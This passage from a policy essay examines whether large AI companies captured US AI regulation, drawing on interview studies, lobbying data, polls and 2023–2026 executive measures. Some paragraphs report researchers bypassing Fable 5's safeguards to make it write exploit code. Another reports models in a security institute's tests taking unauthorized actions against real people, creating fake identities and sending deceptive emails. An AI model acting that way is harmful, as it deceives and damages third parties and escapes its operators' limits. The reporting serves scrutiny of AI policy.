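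Several of the experts' examples of agenda-setting are arguments that venture investors also make: that regulation would make America lose the race with China, that open-source models drive economic growth, and that government should regulate particular uses of AI instead of general-purpose models. But the experts also mentioned voluntary safety policies such as Anthropic's, which one think-tank executive thought in effect set the agenda for later regulation.

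Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said developers had no reason to seek legal barriers yet because they had not turned their models into successful products. The other said such barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer came closer to the critics' charge, saying that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it pays almost nothing while its competitors have to catch up. Salop and Scheffman would call this raising rivals' costs.

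Two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from the EU's AI Act. One of the best-known examples of industry influence on AI law therefore involves an Andreessen Horowitz-backed startup that wanted a weaker rule.

Wei and colleagues found people through their employers, published lists of experts, web searches and referrals from acquaintances, so the sample was not random. They approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time, and the experts included no investors or startup founders. Showing people a list of channels probably also prompted some of their answers. Seventeen interviews can establish that informed observers see a channel in use, but they are weak evidence of how often companies use it or how well it works.

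The interviews also predate most of the policies in dispute. No government in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in early 2024. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American policy. California and the EU have since adopted such rules, so companies now have rules they can try to weaken or use against competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic now earn billions of dollars from their models and compete for the same customers, so the first expert's reason for dismissing legal barriers no longer applies. The other expert's reason is still persuasive for companies at the frontier, but less so for companies that adapt existing models cheaply.

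### Arguments against regulation in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of influence in 100 news articles. They first listed 27 mechanisms that can enable capture, including bribery, lobbying, the revolving door between government and industry, sponsoring conferences and hyping technology. Two researchers then read each article and recorded which mechanisms appeared.

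They took 25 of the articles from a private forum where researchers shared news. The other 75 came from Reuters and covered three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The researchers counted 249 instances of the mechanisms and found at least one in 89 of the 100 articles.

They also found 49 articles containing an argument that, in their view, served to justify capture. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15 and appeals to competitiveness in 12. Others besides companies made these arguments. In eight articles, a government adopted the industry's framing of an issue and someone appealed to competitiveness.

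These counts depend heavily on who picked the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of those from Reuters. The counts also depend on who read the articles. Before discussing their answers, the two readers had recorded exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44, and none of the same ones for the remaining 35. They settled the differences by discussion, but another pair might have settled them differently.

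Some of the mechanisms also differ from capture in the usual sense. One of the most frequent categories, "elusion of law", includes breaking or misreading copyright and privacy laws. Breaking a law is not capture unless the company also influences the officials who should enforce it. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether any mechanism changed a law. Their data cannot support their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency.

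All 11 recurring arguments on their list favor less regulation, later regulation or self-regulation, which is relevant to the investors' charge. None resembles the argument Sacks attributes to Anthropic, that AI is so dangerous the government must control who builds it. The readers could have recorded this argument, since they described arguments in their own words. The British summit in their first period was also largely about catastrophic risk. Either the argument seldom appeared in the articles or the readers did not regard it as serving the companies.

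### Evidence in public comments

According to *Law Proofing the Future*, lawmakers depend on the dominant companies for expertise. Agencies that write AI rules may do the same. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for cases in which companies gain control over a rule by supplying more technical material than anyone else can absorb or answer.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) checked whether businesses supply more evidence than other groups when agencies ask for comments. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets on AI, which are the files agencies open for proposed rules or requests for information. Removing comments shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns and some other material left 2,664. With the help of language models, they extracted the sources each comment cited and sorted them by type.

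Long comments naturally cite more, so the researchers used a statistical model that separates length from the type of commenter:

log(expected citations) = 1.389 + b + 1.261 × (log of length − average log of length)

Here b is zero for a business and has a different value for each other group, such as 0.876 for a university. The last term is zero for a comment of average length, so a business would cite about 4.0 sources (e^1.389) and a university about 9.6 (e^2.265). The model also accounts for differences between dockets and between organizations.

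| Commenter | Expected citations in a comment of average length |
|---|---|
| Individual | 2.5 |
| Business | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 |
| Government body | 8.6 |
| Civil society group | 9.3 |
| University | 9.6 |

Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. These results give little support to the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone. They also fit poorly with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which Tran and colleagues suspect may be a way to delay rules. Casado made such a call on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz.

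Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited laws and court cases more than three times as often as businesses did. Businesses may not need to do all the citing themselves, since a company can describe its products in its own comment and leave the legal argument to its association.

Citations also don't reveal the private knowledge that, in Laffont and Tirole's model, gives a company power over its regulator. A developer that describes its own unpublished test results has no source to cite, and one that withholds them leaves no trace of them in the docket. A comment with many citations can still be biased, because a group can cite thirty papers that all support one side. Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers" because they cite many varied sources, but the study did not examine what claims those sources supported.

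They also could not tell whether any comment changed a rule, since many of the dockets have not produced one. Research on other subjects is divided. They report that early studies found little sign that businesses had more influence than others, while later work by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses did. In a 2026 study of 854 federal rules, Alexander Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often discuss comments mainly to protect a rule in court.

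A company with better access may not bother with the docket. Sacks stopped an executive order in May 2026 with a telephone call.

### Lobbying money

Federal law requires companies to report their lobbying spending every quarter. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that Andreessen Horowitz first registered to lobby in the third quarter of 2023 and spent $120,000, while Anthropic spent at least $50,000. Two years later, Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz had spent $1.3 million in a quarter, more than Anthropic, which had just passed $1 million. Andreessen Horowitz's total also covered lobbying on cryptocurrency and taxes.

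AI developers' lobbying spending kept growing in 2026. In the first half of the year, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its to $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). From July to September, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, all company records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Older companies still spend more; Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. Fortune (2026) reported that six companies, including Google's parent and Meta, employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

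These figures are only roughly comparable. Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the lobbying law's. The totals cover every subject a company lobbies on and leave out other ways of buying influence, such as grants to researchers. Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz also fund rival political groups, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

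The reports show even less about what companies want. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a company that lists a bill may support or oppose it, and that spending money does not mean the company got its way. For example, OpenAI reported lobbying on antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. Developers might use such protection to warn one another about a dangerous flaw, or to coordinate in ways that hurt customers.

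Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told Infobae that all the money is on the side of no regulation. He exaggerates, since Anthropic lobbies on safety standards and has supported some binding rules. More plausibly, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in PYMNTS that companies lobby as much for government support as against regulation. Stigler listed subsidies first among the things an industry can seek from the state, and an AI developer can seek help with data centers or power whether it favors strict or weak safety rules.

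AI companies also have well-funded opponents. Lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Some of the money came from industries that AI threatens. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million, and a society of composers and music publishers paid more than Anthropic did, Bloomberg Government reported. Ball predicted that such groups would try to sway a central AI regulator, but they are already lobbying without one.

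### What the public wants

Opinion polls are the easiest evidence to cite about what the public interest requires. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Navigator is aligned with Democrats, but 61% of the Republicans in its poll also wanted more. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes another poll, in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

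These majorities are large and cross party lines, so they count against the claim that only large companies and a few worried activists want AI rules. They are much less useful for judging a particular bill, because none of these results concerns licensing or coverage thresholds, the main issues in the dispute about capture. Someone who asks for "more regulation" may be thinking of jobs, electricity prices or children's chatbots.

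The wording of a question can also determine the answer. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* reports that 80% of voters would put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. The question presents the two as alternatives, whereas free-market critics believe that innovation benefits the public and that bad rules can harm both. In the same poll, 54% of voters assigned a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation to the technology industry, and 51% assigned it to the federal government.

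People also want conflicting things. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want AI development to slow down, but most also think the United States must develop AI faster than China. When Navigator Research asked people whom they trusted most to regulate AI, they chose independent experts outside both government and the industry. This preference is arguably closer to Ball's licensed private bodies than to a federal agency.

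Despite these majorities, Congress had not passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI by early December 2026. Corrosive capture could explain this, but so could ordinary politics. Navigator's respondents considered AI less urgent than inflation and the economy, and lawmakers who want a law disagree about what it should contain. The polls also don't refute Andreessen's theory, which allows for sincere demand for regulation that large companies then exploit.

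### Whether the researchers assume the answer

Critics of AI regulation can reply that academics find pressure for weak rules because they define deregulation as capture from the start. This reply works well against Birhane and colleagues, who recorded the argument that regulation stifles innovation as a justification for capture without asking whether it was true of the rule in question. For some rules it probably is, since GDPR appears to have reduced investment in European startups. Researchers who treated warnings about dangerous AI the same way could compile a similar list of statements by safety advocates.

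The reply works less well against Wei and his coauthors. Their definition covers rules that are too strict as well as too weak, and they note that most commentators on AI use "capture" only in Stigler's sense. Their experts were free to say that large developers wanted barriers to entry, and few did. Still, experts in 15 of the 17 interviews said that AI regulation should prevent harm. People who start from that goal will naturally worry more about a missing rule than an excessive one. If the sample had included more investors, the interviewees might have worried more about excessive rules.

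Tran and colleagues did not classify what commenters wanted, and companies do not have to state their positions in lobbying reports. The best evidence here about the direction of industry pressure is therefore the interviews, together with Ball's concession that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors. This evidence is not strong, but it suggests that industry pushes for weaker rules.

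The investors' charge could still be true, because it concerns a few companies rather than the whole industry. Suppose two developers out of ten want strict rules that would hold back their rivals, and the other eight want no rules. Researchers who interviewed experts about "the industry" would correctly report pressure for weak rules, and Sacks could still be right about the two. But the two would have to overcome opposition from the other eight, some of which spend more on lobbying.

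Public statements don't reliably show which companies belong to which group. Wei et al. cite press reports that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A company that praises regulation in a hearing and then asks staff to weaken the bill is probably not trying to create a barrier to entry, unless it wants to weaken only its own duties.

Critics can also assume their conclusion by starting from the premise that no AI rule could serve the public, which makes any rule a developer supports capture by definition. Wei and his coauthors question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests, and list Andreessen Horowitz among their examples. Both sides could answer the suspicion by saying in advance what rule, or absence of rules, they would accept as in the public interest.

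### Data that would separate influence from capture

A company has influence if its actions change what officials do. Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture also requires that the change was bad for the public and that the company intended it. Researchers would need different data to test for influence, public harm and intent.

Researchers could measure influence by comparing successive drafts of a rule with what companies asked for. Suppose a draft has 80 requirements. Companies ask the agency to weaken 40 of them, and it weakens 20 of those. It also weakens 8 of the other 40, which nobody objected to. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the companies' requests led the agency to weaken about 12 requirements (20 − 8). Engineers with no stake in the outcome then review the 20 changes that companies asked for and conclude that 15 improved the rule. At most five changes could be capture,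 even though the companies' requests caused about 12.

In practice the two groups would differ, because companies tend to object to the worst-drafted requirements, which the agency might have fixed anyway. Researchers could reduce this problem by studying requests on which companies disagree, such as a duty that Anthropic supports and Andreessen Horowitz opposes. If officials usually sided with the party that had more meetings, regardless of the quality of its evidence, that would suggest influence through access.

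Evidence of intent would have to come from inside companies. Emails and internal forecasts could show whether executives expected a rule to hurt their rivals or a voluntary standard to prevent a law. Outsiders rarely see such documents unless a court or a congressional committee demands them. Records of meetings and calls with officials would also help, though many informal contacts leave no record.

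Even complete records of drafts would miss agenda-setting, the channel that Wei's experts named most often. A company that sets the agenda well may prevent anyone from drafting a rule, and researchers would then have no drafts to compare. They could look instead at similar governments that did draft a rule, but those governments may differ in other ways.

Some of the missing data would be easy to collect. Colorado already requires lobbyists to report whether they support or oppose a bill. If Congress required the same in federal lobbying reports, anyone could check whether a developer that calls for regulation in public is also lobbying for it.

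## Case study: executive orders and whether they favor large AI companies

Interviews and lobbying reports give a rough idea of what companies want from AI policy. Readers can check what some of them got by looking at who bears the burden of each executive measure since 2023, who gains access to officials or models, and who helped write it.

| Measure | Who bears the main burden | Who gains access or influence | Who shaped it |
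|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Developers of the largest models, cloud providers | Members of an advisory board | Federal agencies, drawing on companies' earlier promises |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Developers that submit models | The government and "trusted partners" | Agencies, frontier developers, David Sacks |
| Export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | Anthropic and its customers | The government | Commerce Department, after a report by Amazon researchers |
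| Unpublished framework, August 2026 | Developers of leading closed models | The government and "trusted partners" | Agencies, with a few large companies in the room |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | The six companies that signed | The same six companies | Mark Zuckerberg, with help from Jensen Huang |

### Biden's reporting order

Executive Order 14110 mainly required private companies to report information to the government. Developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and how the model performed in safety tests. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report those clusters. Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order also told the department to write a rule requiring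 cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. Nobody needed permission to build or release anything. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes these requirements as small compared with the system Trump later assembled.

In November 2023 Andreessen, Horowitz and other investors and technologists sent Biden a letter objecting to the order. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also signed the letter. The signers argued that the order defined a "dual-use foundation model" so broadly that it would burden small companies and open-source developers with reporting duties that only large companies could easily handle.

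The definition was indeed broad. It covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. But the reporting duty applied only above the computing threshold. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, released in July 2023, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens of text. By the usual estimate, training it took

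6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ operations

That is less than 1% of the threshold, so a startup could have trained a model of that size without reporting anything. The signers' better point was that the Commerce Department could change the threshold without asking Congress.

Large companies influenced the order's contents. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House to have outsiders test their models and to share information about risks with the government. About three months later, Biden's order made reporting test results compulsory. The duty fell mainly on companies that had already made the promise, so it did little to handicap smaller rivals. The order also directed agencies to promote competition in AI.

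### The AI Safety and Security Board

The order also called for an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids. The Department of Homeland Security named its 22 members in April 2024. In a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, a16z complained that none of them represented startups and that the smallest organization on the board was worth about $1 billion. The op-ed claimed that the true purpose of AI regulation was to suppress open-source innovation and deter startups. It compared AI regulation to Microsoft's attacks on the security of Linux, a free operating system, when Microsoft dominated the market.

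The complaint about membership was fair. A chief executive who sits on such a board meets senior officials regularly and can shape how they think about a risk, which is the kind of agenda-setting Wei's experts described. The department also deliberately left out social media companies, which excluded Meta, then the leading American developer of open-weight models.

The inference about motive was weaker. The board could only give advice, and it included civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials as well as executives. The op-ed said every AI company on the board publicly favored stronger regulation of models. But IBM, whose chief executive was a member, had opposed licensing and had joined Meta in founding an alliance to promote open AI. The department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees in January 2025, before the board had much time to influence policy.

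### Andreessen's account of the White House meetings

Andreessen made a more serious accusation in a December 2024 interview with the journalist Bari Weiss. He said Biden officials had told him in private meetings that May not to fund AI startups, because the government intended to let two or three large companies dominate AI under its close control. He called the meetings "absolutely horrifying" and came away believing that officials wanted this control to extend to the market itself, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). The meetings were an important reason he endorsed Trump.

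If the account is accurate, it is direct evidence of a plan to protect large companies from competition. But Andreessen had financial interests and a political choice to defend, and no recording of the meetings is public. Officials may also have been forecasting. Many people in 2024 expected that only a few companies would be able to afford frontier models, and an official who said so bluntly to an investor could easily have sounded as if they were announcing a policy.

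The administration's later publications do not fit the alleged plan well. In July 2024 the Commerce Department reported that it lacked the evidence to justify restricting open-weight models and recommended monitoring them instead. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 exempted published weights from its export controls. A government trying to reserve AI for two or three closed developers would more likely have restricted open weights. But these documents do not show what anyone said in the meetings, and staff may have wanted a policy that the administration never adopted.

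Sacks endorsed the story in March 2026, when he was still Trump's AI czar. He replied "True" to a clip of Andreessen and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group. Sacks did not work for the Biden administration, so his reply does not independently confirm the story. The staff moves are more relevant, because Laffont and Tirole thought officials might favor a company in the hope of working there later. To show that this happened, someone would have to identify a decision those officials made in Anthropic's favor.

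Techdirt argues that Andreessen and Horowitz mainly wanted access and power. In their July 2024 podcast, they resented that Biden and some agency heads would not meet them, although they had met the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. Few startup founders get such meetings. Andreessen also sat on Meta's board, so he did not represent only little tech.

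### The repeal in January 2025

Trump's repeal ended the reporting duties, and the proposed rules on reporting never took effect. This directly benefited the largest developers and cloud companies, since hardly any startup had been above the thresholds. Investors could still gain indirectly if they had expected the thresholds to fall. Some government testing continued after the repeal. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in August 2024 to let a Commerce Department institute test their models before release, and the institute remained under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

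### Trump's order on frontier models

Trump's main AI order of 2025, signed that December, was aimed at state laws. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, 2026, concerns the models themselves, and in particular how well they can hack. The text in the Federal Register sets out a process with four steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of a model's hacking ability, and choose a threshold.
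2. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that takes part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, although many reports described them as a review before public release. It adds that the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves. The order also gives no criteria for choosing them. A law firm's briefing on Mondaq therefore recommends that companies approach the agencies early to improve their chances of selection. A bank with a Washington office can do that more easily than a ten-person security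 startup, which may be competing with one of the chosen partners.

Developers bear the cost of waiting. Under an earlier draft, which gave the government 90 days, a startup that spends $20 million a month and has nothing else to sell would have spent $60 million before the first partner could use its model. Under the final version, it would spend about $20 million. PPC Land attributes the delay in signing the order to industry pushback, including from Sacks, whose phone call stopped the May signing. In this case, an investor's influence made the policy lighter.

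Frontier developers had influence too. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government as officials developed the order's approach. On the day Trump signed it, OpenAI published a nine-page paper on governing frontier AI, and Altman briefly endorsed the order. The order directs agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group, such as customers or independent researchers. Just Security argues that large companies may prefer this kind of informal arrangement to a comprehensive law if they are confident of their influence.

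### The June 12 directive to Anthropic

Anthropic had little reason for such confidence ten days later. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, it received the Commerce Department's letter restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to selected organizations for defensive work. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply.

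Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find flaws in software. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and found all of them could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers no new capability. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

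Officials described the directive as a response to Anthropic's refusal to cooperate. The Atlantic Council article quotes an unnamed White House official, who told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. Sacks, who had warned in May that voluntary review would turn into licensing, soon explained the new license requirement to the public. He said the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem quickly so it could lift the controls, according to InfoQ (2026).

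The government allowed more than a hundred American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 from June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. "A license is no longer required," the department wrote in a letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

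Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most advanced models, staff to help officials test them, and significant computing power for government research. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Nobody outside the talks knows which of these concessions the government demanded and which Anthropic volunteered.

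Amazon's part in the episode is a weaker example of a large company using the government against a competitor than it first appears. Amazon develops its own models, but it also sells access to Anthropic's and is one of that company's biggest investors, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. There is no public evidence that Amazon asked for one.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Less than two weeks after the directive, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that on June 26 the company released the model to around 20 companies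 whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) puts this more mildly, saying the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government.

OpenAI complied but objected, saying that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and people defending computer networks. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch.

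The 20 companies therefore had at least twelve days with a new model that their competitors could not use. That advantage went to OpenAI's selected customers rather than to OpenAI, which wanted to sell to everyone. Twelve days will rarely decide which company wins a market, but several months might. The June order would not prevent a delay of that length.

### The unpublished August framework

On August 4, officials presented the finished voluntary framework at a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The companies present agreed to it, but the administration declined to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports some of its contents, based on people familiar with it. The framework covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a risk to national security, but one source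 said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers submit a nearly finished model to the government for up to 30 days. The government keeps it in a high-security environment, and even the developer's own employees would have limited access.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that looked more burdensome than Biden's policy. The Center for American Progress, which disagrees with Thierer about most regulation, used the same term. It argues that the government's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single step did. The government shut down one company's model after the company refused a request, then asked a second company to hold back a model and later told that company when it could launch.

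The comparison with licensing is reasonable, though incomplete. Under a licensing law, a developer knows that it needs permission, what it must show to get it and how to appeal a refusal. Under the framework, it can legally release a model without asking, but it may suspect that the Commerce Department will respond with another letter. The framework therefore allows more freedom than a license in some cases, but it is nearly always less predictable. The comparison also rests on only one directive and one request. If a developer releases a covered model without review and the government does nothing, the case for calling the system licensing will be much weaker.

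The framework appears to omit open-weight models, which is hard to reconcile with a scheme to protect closed developers. The omission lets open-weight competitors, including the Chinese companies that worry Washington most, avoid a month's delay. But Nolan reports that some developers fear the omission because customers may prefer a model that the government has examined. A bank might treat the review as a seal of approval, much as websites kept Google and dropped smaller vendors when GDPR took effect. The framework could therefore help open-weight developers catch up technically while driving away cautious customers.

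The secrecy itself burdens small developers, because one that cannot see the threshold cannot tell investors whether its next model will face a delay, while a company that has seen the framework can plan around it. Twenty-eight groups asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (ARI, 2026), organized by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture". The signers included free-market groups such as R Street and Americans for Prosperity, as well as Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America, which usually favor regulation. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, reported in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still secret on October 13.

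### The White House Accord

The accord of September 29 is the clearest case of a company writing a policy it would then have to follow. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sat beside House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president and discussed concerns about AI regulation. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea for the accord came out of that conversation. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang, the head of Nvidia, and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). The signing took place about a week after the dinner.

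The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and deployment, including whether it hacks into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

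Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Amazon, Microsoft, AMD and Palantir sent executives to the meeting, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists them among those that did not sign.

The accord had no dates at first. On December 3 the companies agreed that by December 31 they would form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. They also agreed to set minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim to hold a first board committee meeting by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

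#### Whether turning the accord into law would protect its signers

The accord says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The opinion blog AI Central considers this line the accord's real value to the companies. It argues that the signers already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight, so a law based on the accord would cost them almost nothing, while open-weight developers and midsize competitors would have to build all three. A former congressional staffer described the same tactic to Wei.

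Suppose a competitor with $300 million in revenue had to spend $4 million a year on a team, $3 million on audits and $1 million on new directors and their staff, a total of 2.7% of its revenue. A signer with $10 billion in revenue that already spends $30 million on the same things would pay nothing extra. A $500 million revenue threshold like California's would exempt the competitor, so the accord's effect on competition depends mostly on the threshold, which the accord does not specify.

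Two details of the accord would matter even with a threshold. Large public companies must already have independent directors on their audit committees, but a startup's board often consists of founders and investors, so adding independent members would change who controls the startup as well as what it spends. Open-weight developers would also struggle to meet the duty to monitor models during deployment, unless lawmakers interpreted it to cover only models that a company runs itself. Nvidia publishes open-weight models, so at least one signer has a reason to want that interpretation.

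AI Central also notes that the accord is less demanding than what the companies had publicly called for that September. This does not fit its own theory well, because a company trying to keep out competitors gains nothing from a voluntary accord unless a law follows. Zuckerberg's conversation with Johnson fits a different motive, which is to offer Washington mild commitments before it imposes strict rules. That would be closer to corrosive capture if the public needed binding rules and the accord delayed them.

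Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was only a start. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended without signing. They are poor examples of companies that codification would crush, since both could easily afford the four layers. Smaller developers have more to fear from a law, and none of them signed.

### The security case

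The administration's stated reasons for acting do not depend on competition among AI companies. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the June order aims to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. In April, Anthropic had announced that its model Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. InfoQ reported in June that the model had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

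An AI model's ability to find security flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets the model first. Suppose a company needs three weeks to fix a flaw and distribute the repair. If everyone receives the model on the same day, an attacker who finds the flaw at once has three weeks to use it. If the company gets the model 30 days earlier and finds the flaw in the first week, it can finish the repair before the attacker has the model. This defense requires giving trusted partners early access, which critics see as favoritism.

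The same reasoning helps explain why large companies would dominate the list of partners. One fix by a company whose software runs on a billion devices protects far more people than one by a startup with a thousand customers. This reasoning does not explain why the selection criteria are missing, and it applies less well to a company that wants early access mainly to build a better product. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible recipients of defensive tools, and none of them could easily compete for a place on the list.

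Keeping the tests secret also has a security justification. Attackers could learn from a published benchmark which techniques the government fears most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But officials could publish who is eligible for review, how long it lasts and how to appeal without revealing the test questions.

Later events made the general concern more credible. In July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its hacking tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the tests are weak evidence of how the public version of Fable 5 would have behaved. The results are a stronger argument for examining such models before release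 than for the June 12 directive, which responded to a narrower problem.

### Capture by industry and leverage over industry

Critics who say executive policy favors large companies tend to confuse regulatory capture with political leverage, in which officials use their power over companies to get things the companies would rather not give. Both can produce private meetings, vague criteria and a short list of favored partners, so these signs are not enough to tell them apart. Evidence of what each side wanted beforehand is more informative.

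By that test, the June 12 directive looks like leverage. Anthropic opposed it, lost its newest product for 19 days and made commitments to get it back. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which made a continuing dispute expensive. The directive would be leverage even if the security concern was fully justified, because a government can use pressure for good reasons. It also counts against the simplest version of the capture charge, since a government working to protect the leading developers would be unlikely to start by switching off one of their best models.

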